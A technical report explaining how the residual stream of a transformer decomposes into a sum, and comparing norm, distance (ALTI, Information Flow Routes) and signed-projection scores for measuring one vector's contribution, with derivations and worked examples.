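# How to score one vector's contribution to a sum in a transformer's residual stream

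## How a transformer's internal vector breaks into a sum

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in models that generate text, outputs a score for every possible next token. In between, it computes with vectors (long lists of numbers), one for each token position. The vector at each position is the sum of many vectors produced by different parts of the network. Researchers who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs often want to know how much one of these vectors contributed to the total. They have several scores for this, which can give very different results, sometimes even on whether a vector helped or hindered.

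### The residual stream

The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the length of these lists at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block moves information between token positions. A feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector at a position; each computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there:

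$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}_i$$

Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. If we apply the two additions layer after layer, the residual stream at position $i$ after $L$ layers is

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{Attn}_i^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{FFN}_i^{(l)}$$

that is, the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added since. At the end the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so each logit is also a sum with one term per block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out. (There is a complication,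 layer normalization, which comes up below.)

Some new designs do not have a single residual stream. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with hyper-connections, which keeps several parallel streams per position and mixes them through learned matrices at every layer. The paper notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and so do not apply directly to such a model.

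### Inside the attention block

An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. For position $i$, a head computes an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for each position $j$ it can look at. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head then does three things. It multiplies each token's vector $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a much shorter value vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It averages the value vectors using the attention weights. And it multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the full size of the residual stream. Since multiplication by $W_O$ is linear, the order of the last two steps makes no difference, and we can move $W_O$ inside the sum:

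$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\big(x_j W_V W_O\big) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \tilde v_j$$

*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) calls $\tilde v_j$ a projected value vector. It is the vector the head would write if it gave all of its attention to token $j$. The rearrangement assigns each attended token its own vector and gives the same numbers as the usual computation, but it is far slower, so no one would run a model this way.

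This decomposition also shows why an attention weight is a poor measure of contribution. A large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) made this argument with BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words. In a typical BERT head, the standard deviation of the projected value vectors' lengths was about 22% of their mean, so ranking the vectors by weight can give a different order from ranking them by what the head adds.

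Going from one head to the whole block takes one more step. Standard code stacks the heads' results end to end and multiplies the stack by one big output matrix. If we cut that matrix into one slab per head, the product becomes a sum over heads. Adding the incoming residual vector and the biases (constant vectors learned in training) gives

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, \tilde v_j^{h} + b$$

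The biases can be grouped in more than one way. A head may add a constant $b_V$ to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the head's output then always contains exactly one copy of $b_V W_O$, whatever it attends to. Kobayashi and colleagues count this constant as part of each token's vector, while *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) gathers all such constants into a separate term. The total is the same either way. Many recent models, including Llama, have no such biases, so this choice doesn't arise.

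The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, although they also depend on the tokens. A token that reduces the attention weights on other tokens changes how much those tokens add to the sum, but its own summand does not include this effect.

The output of a feed-forward block is also a sum, with one term per neuron. Each term is the neuron's fixed output vector multiplied by its activation. But the activations come from a nonlinear function of the whole incoming vector, so there is no exact way to divide a neuron's output among the tokens or heads that fed it. To approximate the blocks, Mickus and colleagues fitted a linear map to each feed-forward block of BERT, using about 900,000 tokens, but this left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained.

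### Layer normalization and the frozen scale

Transformers also rescale vectors as they go. The usual operation, layer normalization, takes a vector $y$, subtracts the mean $m(y)$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(y)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{\sigma(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and so is multiplying by the gain. The one step that breaks additivity is the division, because the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. The standard remedy is to run the model, record the value of $\sigma(y)$, and treat it from then on as a constant. With $y = z_1 + \dots + z_n$, this gives what Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language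 Models*, describe as a distributive law:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_k \frac{z_k - m(z_k)}{\sigma(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Layer normalization divides every summand by the same scale, computed from the whole sum. The mean subtraction and the gain can then merge into the next weight matrix. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, drops the mean subtraction but still divides by a scale that depends on the whole vector, so its summands can be treated the same way.

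How each term in the sum is calculated depends on where the model applies normalization. BERT normalizes the stream itself after every block, so each later normalization rescales a vector from an early layer, and Mickus and colleagues have to divide that vector by the product of all the later scales. Most newer models normalize only the copy that a block takes as input and leave the stream itself unchanged.

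With the scale frozen, the sum above describes the actual forward pass exactly, but it doesn't correctly predict what would happen without one of the summands, because removing a summand also changes the scale. Suppose normalization just divides by length, and the stream is the sum of $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$. The total has length 5, so the normalized vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, of which $a$ supplies $(0.6, 0)$. If the scale stayed at 5, deleting $a$ would leave $(0, 0.8)$. In fact, the scale drops to 4 and the result is $(0, 1)$. The presence of $a$ therefore shrinks $b$'s effect by a fifth, which the frozen-scale sum doesn't attribute to $a$.

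In real models the gap is substantial. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured it for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They found each head's true effect on the correct token's logit by subtracting its output from the final residual stream and recomputing the final scale, and compared this with the head's contribution to that logit with the scale frozen. On average the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a copy of the model fine-tuned with a fixed constant in place of each scale, the difference was exactly zero, as follows from the algebra.

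In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied what they call self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for some of the loss when someone disables an earlier part. Disabling a head tends to shorten the final residual stream, which lowers the scale the stream is divided by and amplifies every remaining logit contribution. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale fell every time they set the head's output to zero, and about 91% of the time when they replaced it with the head's output from unrelated text. They attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to the change in scale alone.

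Some neurons seem to work mainly through the scale. Baroni and colleagues studied "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights but push all logits by nearly the same amount. Softmax ignores a uniform push, so these neurons appear to have almost no effect when the scale is frozen. Yet replacing the activation of any of the top three with its average made the original model's predictions worse, but not those of the copy with fixed scales.

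Removing the scale avoids the problem. Baroni and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, which raised cross-entropy loss by about 0.03 for the largest, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an increase of only 0.0087 for a modified model of GPT-2's size. But removing the scale takes extra training and produces a slightly different model, so anyone who wants to study a model as its developers released it has to use the frozen scale and keep in mind what it leaves out.

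### Choosing the summands and the total

One can split the residual stream by layer, head, neuron, attended token, or head-token pair, and each list of summands adds up to the same vector. Rushing and Nanda count anything that adds its output to the stream as a component, down to individual neurons. Mickus and colleagues use a coarser split, grouping the summands in BERT into four terms for the input, attention, feed-forward blocks and biases.

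The choice of summands can change what an analyst sees. If two heads attend to the same token and write large, opposite vectors, a list of head-token pairs shows both vectors, but a list of tokens adds them together into one summand close to zero.

The analyst also chooses the total. Cunningham and Muça Cirone score the same weighted vector $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ against the output of its own head and, separately, against the combined output of all heads in the block. A token's vector may well reinforce its head's output but oppose the block's if the head's output opposes that of the other heads.

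A vector's measured share of the sum can depend heavily on which parts of the computation are included. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) compared the length of what a position in BERT receives from other tokens with the length of what it keeps from its own. The other tokens' share averaged 85% when they looked only at the attention output, 22% when they added the incoming residual vector to the sum, and 19% when they also included layer normalization. They used the same model, texts and method of measurement throughout.

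A head's output vector becomes a term in the sum only after multiplication by $W_O$. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores heads by the average length of their output vectors before this multiplication. $W_O$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a head with a long vector at this stage does not necessarily add a long vector to the stream.

### What is one summand's share?

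Once the analyst has chosen the summands and the total, the problem is to determine each summand $z_i$'s share of the output vector $y = z_1 + \dots + z_n$.

When all the vectors in a sum point the same way, their shares are easy to agree on. If one vector is 10 units long and another is 9, both pointing east, the total is 19 and the shares are 10/19 and 9/19. If the second vector points west instead, the total is 1 unit east. The two vectors are still nearly equal in length. Measured along the direction of the total, the first contributes 10 times the total and the second contributes −9 times. Removing the western vector raises the total from 1 to 10 units east, while removing the eastern one leaves 9 units west. All of these statements are true of the same sum, and it isn't obvious that any of them best defines "share".

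The source of the trouble is cancellation: summands point in opposing directions, and the total comes out shorter than their lengths added up. For two vectors,

$$\|z_1 + z_2\|^2 = \|z_1\|^2 + \|z_2\|^2 + 2\, z_1 \cdot z_2$$

and cancellation is the case in which the last term is negative. A total can fall short of the added lengths without it. Perpendicular arrows of 3 and 4 units make a total of 5, not 7, but neither undoes any part of the other.

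Trained models appear to contain opposing summands. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads erase information by writing the negative of what an earlier part of the model added. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in a sequence, which often receives much of the attention, tends to have projected value vectors that point against those of the other tokens.

Existing scores fall into three families. Norm scores, which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for attention in 2020, measure a summand's contribution by its length. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced distance scores, which are higher the closer a summand lies to the output vector. Projection scores measure how far a summand extends along a chosen direction, either the direction of the output vector or one that raises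 a particular output token's logit. They are negative when the summand points the opposite way.

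## Scoring by length and by distance to the output

### The norm score

The simplest way to score a summand is by its length. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020 for the vectors that a single attention head adds up:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|$$

The norm score is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the projected value vector. The argument for it is that a longer vector contributes more to a sum, so a tiny vector contributes little even with a large weight. Kobayashi and colleagues object to gradients on the same grounds, because the derivative of a weighted sum with respect to one of its inputs is the weight on that input, whatever the input's length.

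In BERT the correction matters most for tokens with little content. Earlier analyses had found that BERT's heads put a lot of attention on periods, commas and the separator token that ends each stretch of text, although changing the attention on the separator had little effect on the model's predictions. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens add little to the heads' outputs, because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits the idea that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, while the attention weights showed no such pattern.

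They also tested the score against human judgement, using a model that translates German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score, then compared these pairs with pairs that people had marked. In the best layer, attention weights gave an error rate of 29.8% and norms gave 25.0%. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Much of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which gets a lot of attention but has short vectors.

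So there is good evidence that norms improve on raw weights. What they guarantee about a sum is more limited. *One Token Is Enough* (a paper on language models that generate text by diffusion) relies on the triangle inequality, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies it to a head's value vectors $v_j$:

$$\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

A head that attends mostly to tokens with short value vectors must have a short output, and so leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. But the inequality gives only an upper limit on the output's length, since long vectors can cancel. A short summand can also be important: if the longer ones cancel almost completely, it may be nearly all that remains. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object to norm scores because such scores leave out this interference between tokens.

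### Lengths before and after adding

A token usually contributes to a position through several heads. To get one score for the token, an analyst can add the heads' vectors and measure the length of the result, or measure each vector's length and add the lengths. If two heads write vectors of length 5 in opposite directions for the same token, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 10.

Kobayashi and colleagues used both in the same paper. To extract word pairs from a whole layer, they added the heads' vectors for each German word and took the length of the sum. To rank the layers, they measured each head's vectors separately and added the average lengths. When they matched German words to the model's English input word, the top-ranked layer had the lowest error rate, the 25.0% given above. But when they matched them to the word the model would output next, the top-ranked layer had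 an error rate of 83.0%, against 41.4% for the best layer. They left finding the reason to future work.

In 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues extended the norm score to the whole attention block, including the incoming residual vector and layer normalization. Each token $j$ now has a single summand $z_j$, which is everything the heads write for it, rescaled with the frozen scale. The summand for the position's own token also includes the incoming residual vector. To find how much a position takes from its context, they computed the ratio

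$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j\ne i} z_j\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j\ne i} z_j\big\| + \|z_i\|}$$

The shares of 85%, 22% and 19% in the previous section were calculated with this measure. The 19% is an average over positions and layers in BERT-base, where individual values ran from 1.3% to 61.3%. An earlier method, attention rollout, was based on the assumption that attention and the residual vector count equally, which puts the ratio near 50%.

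Kobayashi and colleagues trace the low values to several causes. They estimate that the value and output matrices in BERT-base shrink a typical vector to about 88% of its length, averaged over layers. High attention weights often fall on short vectors. The learned gain in layer normalization also reduces attention's contribution relative to that of the residual connection. In BERT's smallest version, the matrices lengthen vectors instead, and the ratio was 37%.

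The ratio also depends on adding the context vectors together before measuring their length. Suppose a position receives 100 context vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and its own summand has length 40. The context vectors add up to a vector of length 10, so the ratio is 10/50, or 20%. If the lengths were measured before adding, it would be 100/140, or 71%. The two figures differ because the context vectors point in different directions, even though none of them cancel. The 20% figure measures the combined contribution of the context to the position, while the 71% figure counts each token's contribution separately. A norm score is hard to interpret unless the analyst states which of these it measures.

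### ALTI and closeness to the output

Ferrando and colleagues kept this decomposition of the attention block but scored each vector by its closeness to the output vector instead of its length. They call their method ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) and give two reasons for the change.

One problem with scoring by length is that it ignores direction. In many transformers, the output vectors at different positions point in roughly the same direction, so the cosine similarity between two random ones tends to be close to 1. The summands' directions vary much more, and in the early layers they look almost random. Two summands of equal length can therefore relate to the output in very different ways.

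The other reason is that a few entries of these vectors are disproportionately large. Euclidean length squares every entry, so these outlier dimensions dominate it. If a vector has 768 entries, as in BERT-base, and one entry is 30 while the rest are 1, the outlier makes up 54% of the squared length. The Manhattan length, which is the sum of the entries' absolute values, is 797, and the outlier makes up less than 4% of it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore use Manhattan distance. This reduces the influence of outliers but doesn't remove it, since an outlier of 800 would still make up about half of the Manhattan length.

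The calculation starts with the Manhattan distance from each summand to the output vector:

$$d_i = \|y - z_i\|_1$$

The smaller the distance, the larger the contribution should be, so the next step subtracts it from the Manhattan length of $y$. A vector of all zeros, which contributes nothing, lies at a distance of exactly $\|y\|_1$ from $y$ and gets a score of zero. A summand scores above zero only if it is closer to $y$ than the zero vector is. Summands that are farther away would come out negative, and ALTI sets them to zero:

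$$p_i = \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - d_i\big)$$

Finally, ALTI divides by the total, so that the scores for one output vector add up to 1:

$$c_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Doing this for every position gives a table of shares for each layer, with one row per output vector and one column per token. ALTI multiplies the tables of successive layers, as attention rollout does with attention weights, to estimate how much of each input token reaches a position at the top of the model. Clipping makes the entries of each table non-negative, and the division makes each row sum to 1. The product of the tables keeps both properties, so one can read each of its rows as the input tokens' shares of one output vector.

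In removal tests on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, most of ALTI's advantage over norm scores came from using distance to the output instead of length. Switching to Manhattan distance added a smaller gain.

In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, the same group (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) applied the score to translation models. These have cross-attention blocks, in which the heads attend to the source sentence while the residual vector carries information from the words translated so far. The paper therefore treats the residual vector as a separate summand in these blocks, whereas ALTI had merged it with the heads' output for the position's own token. On German-to-English word alignment, using one of the later layers, the error rate was 47.7% with attention weights, 41.4% with norms and 38.8% with distances. Including the residual vector and layer normalization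 in the norm score didn't help (42.5%), so the gain seems to come from the distance formula. The paper cautions that agreement with human word alignments doesn't guarantee a faithful account of what the model does.

### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024) brought the formula to current language models in *Information Flow Routes*. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the residual stream vectors before and after each block, and whose edges are the summands that make up each vector. Their program starts from the final vector at one position and computes the clipped, normalized distance score of every incoming edge. It keeps the edges that score above a threshold (0.03 or 0.04 in their examples with GPT-2 Small), then repeats the process for the nodes at the other end of those edges. Unlike ALTI, the method doesn't multiply scores across layers.

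This method needs only one run of the model. It took about 5 seconds on a batch of 50 examples of a standard test task, compared with 8 minutes for a method that changes activations one at a time and reruns the model. Researchers were still using it as a baseline in autumn 2026. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with it on Qwen3-8B, and *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same on models that take images as well as text.

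Ferrando and Voita also changed the order of the steps. ALTI adds up what all heads write for a token and scores the sum, while Information Flow Routes scores each head-token pair separately and then adds the scores. Suppose two heads write opposite vectors for the same token, one along the output vector and one against it. In ALTI the vectors cancel before scoring, so they add nothing to the token's score. In Information Flow Routes the vector along the output can get a positive score while the other gets zero, so the token's total is positive even though the two vectors sum to zero.

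Scores also depend on how finely each block is split. Ferrando and Voita found that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than attention heads. They expected this because they split the attention block into many pieces and leave the feed-forward block whole. Splitting a feed-forward block with a share of 0.3 into a hundred equal pieces would give each piece a share of about 0.003, below the threshold.

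### What the distance formula measures

The derivations below are original to this report. They use only the formula for the score and hold the attention weights and the normalization scale fixed, although deleting a summand would change the scale.

The output vector is the sum of all the summands, so $y - z_i$ is the sum of all the others, biases included. The score before clipping is therefore

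$$\|y\|_1 - \|y - z_i\|_1 = \|y\|_1 - \Big\|\sum_{k\ne i} z_k\Big\|_1$$

The distance score is the Manhattan length that the total loses when we delete $z_i$. The norm score measures how far the total moves, since deleting $z_i$ changes it by exactly $-z_i$. The two scores can differ a lot because a vector can move a long way without getting shorter. By the triangle inequality, the loss in Manhattan length is never more than the Manhattan length of $z_i$.

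Manhattan length is a sum over entries, so we can look at one entry at a time. Write $z$ for the summand, $y^{(m)}$ and $z^{(m)}$ for the $m$-th entries, and $u = \operatorname{sign}(y^{(m)})\, z^{(m)}$ for how far the summand pushes that entry in the direction it ends up. As long as $y^{(m)}$ isn't zero,

$$|y^{(m)}| - |y^{(m)} - z^{(m)}| = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \le |y^{(m)}| \\ 2|y^{(m)}| - u & \text{if } u > |y^{(m)}| \end{cases}$$

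An entry that pushes the wrong way counts against the summand in full. One that pushes the right way counts in its favour, but only up to the size of the total. Beyond that point the score falls again. It is back to zero when the summand's entry is twice the total's, and negative after that. Adding up all the entries gives

$$\|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1 = \operatorname{sign}(y)\cdot z \;-\; 2\sum_m \max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(y^{(m)})\,z^{(m)} - |y^{(m)}|\big)$$

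where $\operatorname{sign}(y)$ is the vector of plus and minus ones that matches the signs of $y$. The first term is a signed projection, up to a constant factor. Added over all summands and the biases, it comes to exactly $\|y\|_1$. The second term is a penalty for overshooting. If no summand overshoots and none has a negative score, ALTI's shares are just these projections divided by their sum.

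A summand can only overshoot in an entry if the others, taken together, push that entry back the other way. The penalty therefore applies exactly where summands cancel. With just two summands the effect is easy to see, because deleting one leaves the other:

$$p_1 = \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|z_2\|_1\big), \qquad p_2 = \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|z_1\|_1\big)$$

If a sum has only two vectors and both are longer than the total, both score zero. This happens with the vectors of 10 units east and 9 units west in the previous section, and the final division then becomes zero divided by zero. A real model usually has other summands that score above zero. Suppose $a$ and $-a$ cancel exactly and a third vector $c$ makes up the whole total. If $a$ is at least twice as long as $c$, then $c$ gets a share of 100% and the other two get zero. That is reasonable if the pair always occurs together, since deleting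 both changes nothing. But deleting only one of them would move the total by more than the total's length.

More generally, any summand at least twice as long as the output vector $y$ scores zero, even if it points in the same direction as $y$. This is because its distance to $y$ is at least its own length minus the length of $y$, and therefore at least the length of $y$.

### The Euclidean version

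Suppose we use Euclidean distance instead. A summand then scores above zero if $\|y - z\| < \|y\|$. Squaring both sides and expanding the left gives

$$\|y\|^2 - 2\,y\cdot z + \|z\|^2 < \|y\|^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2\,y\cdot z > \|z\|^2$$

A summand needs a positive dot product with the output vector to get a positive score, but that is not sufficient. If $\theta$ is the angle between the summand $z$ and the output $y$, the score is positive when $\|z\| < 2\|y\|\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees, the summand has to be shorter than the output. At 80 degrees, it has to be shorter than about 35% of the output's length, and at 90 degrees no length gives a positive score. The summands with a positive score are those whose tips lie inside a ball that is centered at the tip of $y$ and whose surface passes through the origin.

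If a summand $z$ is very short compared with the output $y$ and not nearly perpendicular to it, its distance score is close to $\|z\|\cos\theta$, the projection of $z$ onto the direction of $y$. Distance and projection scores therefore tend to agree when every summand is small compared with the total, and to differ when large summands cancel.

The choice of distance can also decide whether a summand's score is positive or zero. Suppose the output is the earlier vector, with one entry of 30 and 767 entries of 1, and a summand has 3 in the outlier entry and −0.1 in each of the others. The summand has the same sign as the output in the outlier entry and the opposite sign everywhere else. Deleting it would lower the Euclidean length slightly, so its Euclidean score is positive. But deleting it would raise the Manhattan length from 797 to about 871, so its ALTI score is zero. Which score is more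 useful depends on how much the later layers use the outlier entry, which neither distance measures.

Manhattan distance also has a drawback, because it depends on the choice of axes. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular and add up to $(2, 0)$. The total has a Manhattan length of 2, and so does what remains after deleting either vector, so both score zero. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees puts each along an axis, and each then gets a share of one half. With Euclidean distance, each gets one half both before and after the rotation. A summand can therefore lose its credit under ALTI because it cancels with others in some entries, even when no two summands point in opposing directions as whole vectors.

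### Opposing and irrelevant summands

A summand that opposes the output vector $y$ scores zero in both versions. The Euclidean version also gives zero to a summand perpendicular to $y$, and the Manhattan version gives zero to one whose components matching the signs of $y$ have the same total size as those opposing them. An analyst therefore can't tell from a zero score whether a vector opposes the output or is unrelated to it.

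Removing the clipping doesn't solve this. Opposing summands would then have negative scores, but so would perpendicular ones and any that point in the same direction as the total but are more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues also set negative scores to zero, but they clip a projection, which is negative only when a summand opposes the total. Removing their clipping would therefore show which summands oppose it.

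Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that distance scores, like norms, neglect interference between tokens. The objection applies less directly to distance scores, since a distance score depends on the sum of the other vectors. But it doesn't show which kind of interference took place. Liang and colleagues argue that a method of this kind should separate the words that support a model's response from those that oppose it, and a clipped distance score cannot do so. In Information Flow Routes, clipping also affects the graph itself. A head whose vectors all work against the total scores zero on every edge, so it drops out, along with any earlier component that reaches the prediction only through that head.

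## Scoring by signed projection

The sign of a projection score shows whether a summand increases or decreases the sum's component along the chosen direction, which a clipped distance score can't show. The simplest choice of direction is the output vector.

### The projection share

Mickus and colleagues wanted to know how much of a BERT vector came from each of their four terms. The measure had to respond both to a term's direction relative to the total and to its relative size. They chose the dot product of the term and the total, divided by the squared length of the total:

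$$s_i = \frac{z_i \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

The shares sum to 1 because the dot product distributes over addition:

$$\sum_i s_i = \frac{\big(\sum_i z_i\big)\cdot y}{\|y\|^2} = \frac{y \cdot y}{\|y\|^2} = 1$$

The shares add up to 1 even if the vectors partly cancel, as long as the list of vectors is complete and their sum $y$ isn't zero. But an individual share can be negative or greater than 1. For example, if one vector is 10 units east and the other is 9 units west, their shares are 10 and −9.

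In their ICML 2026 paper, Cunningham and Muça Cirone apply the same formula to attended tokens and call the results contribution weights. Within one head, the summand is $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ and the total is the head's output $o_i$. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the share splits into three factors:

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

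A token's share of the output is the product of its attention weight, the length of its projected value vector relative to the output's, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The first two factors multiplied together are the norm score divided by the output's length. Projection adds the cosine, which determines the share's sign because the other factors can't be negative. Suppose a token gets 60% of the attention, but its projected value vector is half as long as the output and points 120 degrees away from it. Its share is 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.15. A token with 10% of the attention, a vector twice as long as the output and a cosine of 0.9 has a share of 0.1 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

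The sign of a share can depend on whether the total is the head's output or the whole block's. For example, in head A of a two-head block, token $p$ adds 3 units west and token $q$ adds 2 units east, so the head's output is 1 unit west. Head B adds 5 units east, so the block's output is 4 units east. Relative to head A's output, $p$'s share is 3 and $q$'s is −2. Relative to the block's output, which points the opposite way, $p$'s share is −0.75, $q$'s is 0.5 and head B's is 1.25.

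The within-head version describes what makes up a single head's output. Like attention weights, its shares sum to 1 in every head, however little the head writes. The across-head shares sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, so one head's shares add up to that head's share of the block's output.

*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a close variant of this score to find neurons that a model relies on for one kind of text, such as code. It takes the dot product of each neuron's output with its block's output, then divides by the length of the block's output instead of the squared length. The scores of all the neurons in a block therefore sum almost exactly to the length of the block's output. The method collects scores over many token positions and ranks neurons higher when their scores are positive on average and steady. A neuron ranks low if its output points along the block's output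 on some inputs and against it on others.

### Why the dot product?

Game theory gives a better reason to use the formula than the fact that its scores sum to 1, which is true of almost any set of scores divided by its total. The Shapley value divides a group's result among its members by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) proves that when the result is the variance of a sum of random quantities, each quantity's Shapley value is its covariance with the total.

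The same algebra works for the squared length of a sum of vectors. Adding $z_i$ to a partial sum $q$ raises the squared length by $\|z_i\|^2 + 2\,z_i \cdot q$. Any other summand comes before $z_i$ in half of the possible orders, so the average increase is

$$\|z_i\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne i} z_i \cdot z_k = z_i \cdot y$$

The projection share of a summand $z_i$ is its dot product with the sum $y$, divided by $\|y\|^2$. Expanding $\|y\|^2$ gives an interaction term, $2\,z_i \cdot z_k$, for every pair of summands, and the formula splits this term equally between the two.

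This also shows how projection relates to the other two families of scores. A summand added first contributes $\|z_i\|^2$, the square of its norm score, to the total's squared length. If it is added last, it contributes $2\,z_i\cdot y - \|z_i\|^2$. This is how much the squared length falls if we delete the summand, and it is positive exactly when the Euclidean distance score is. The dot product is the midpoint of the two contributions. For the vector of 10 units east in the example above, the contributions are 100 and −80, and their midpoint is 10.

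Splitting interactions equally makes sense if both summands are equally responsible for them. In a transformer, one may be more responsible, because a later layer's output can depend on what earlier layers wrote. If a late head cancels an early head's output, one could reasonably assign the whole interaction to the late head.

### Logit contributions

The projection share measures a contribution to the output vector, but often we want to explain the model's choice of token, which depends only on certain directions in the final residual stream. Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of a component's output and the token's unembedding vector, the column of the unembedding matrix that produces the token's logit. Ferrando and colleagues explain in their primer that this works for a head, a neuron or a single attended token.

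Let $w_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, $\bar w$ the average over the vocabulary, $\gamma$ the gain of the final normalization and $\sigma$ its frozen scale. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit contribution of a summand is

$$\ell_t(z_i) = \frac{\big(\gamma \odot (w_t - \bar w)\big)\cdot z_i}{\sigma}$$

All summands share the same direction and scale, so their contributions add up:

$$\sum_i \ell_t(z_i) = \frac{\big(\gamma \odot (w_t - \bar w)\big)\cdot y}{\sigma} = \text{logit}_t - \text{average logit}$$

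With layer normalization, one first subtracts each summand's mean from its entries, and the learned bias adds a constant to the sum.

The score subtracts $\bar w$ because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron that adds (3, 1, 1, 1) gives the same probabilities as one that adds (6, 4, 4, 4). Their contributions to the first token are 3 and 6 without centering, but both are 1.5 after centering.

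*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) centers the logits and freezes the scale in this way to score whole layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) does the same for individual neurons and attention-head channels. Oskin's sum leaves out the token and position embeddings, so it gives only what the blocks add to the logit.

Instead of centering, one can compare two tokens by replacing $\bar w$ with the second token's unembedding vector. Anything added equally to both then cancels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared the sum of the contributions with the actual difference between two logits, and found average errors of 0.045 in a Qwen model and 0.048 in SmolLM3. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions summed to 0.04 more than the actual difference of 4.31.

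The choice of comparison changes what the score means. Suppose a head raises the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" by 3 each and leaves every other token's logit alone. Its centered contribution to "Paris" is almost 3, and its contribution to "Paris" over "London" is exactly 3, but its contribution to "Paris" over "Lyon" is zero because it raises both French cities equally.

A vector's projection share can differ greatly from its contribution to a logit. Suppose the final vector $(10, 1)$ is the sum of $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the token's direction is $(0, 1)$. The first summand has a 99% share but contributes nothing to the logit, which comes entirely from the second summand, whose share is 1%.

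### Weak points of the projection share

Signed projection gives long vectors an advantage, because a long vector helps set the direction of the sum it is projected onto. Let $r$ be the sum of the other vectors. Then $z_i \cdot y = \|z_i\|^2 + z_i \cdot r$, where the first term is always positive and grows with the square of the vector's length. If the sum consists of two perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, their shares are 9/25 and 16/25, although the second is only a third longer.

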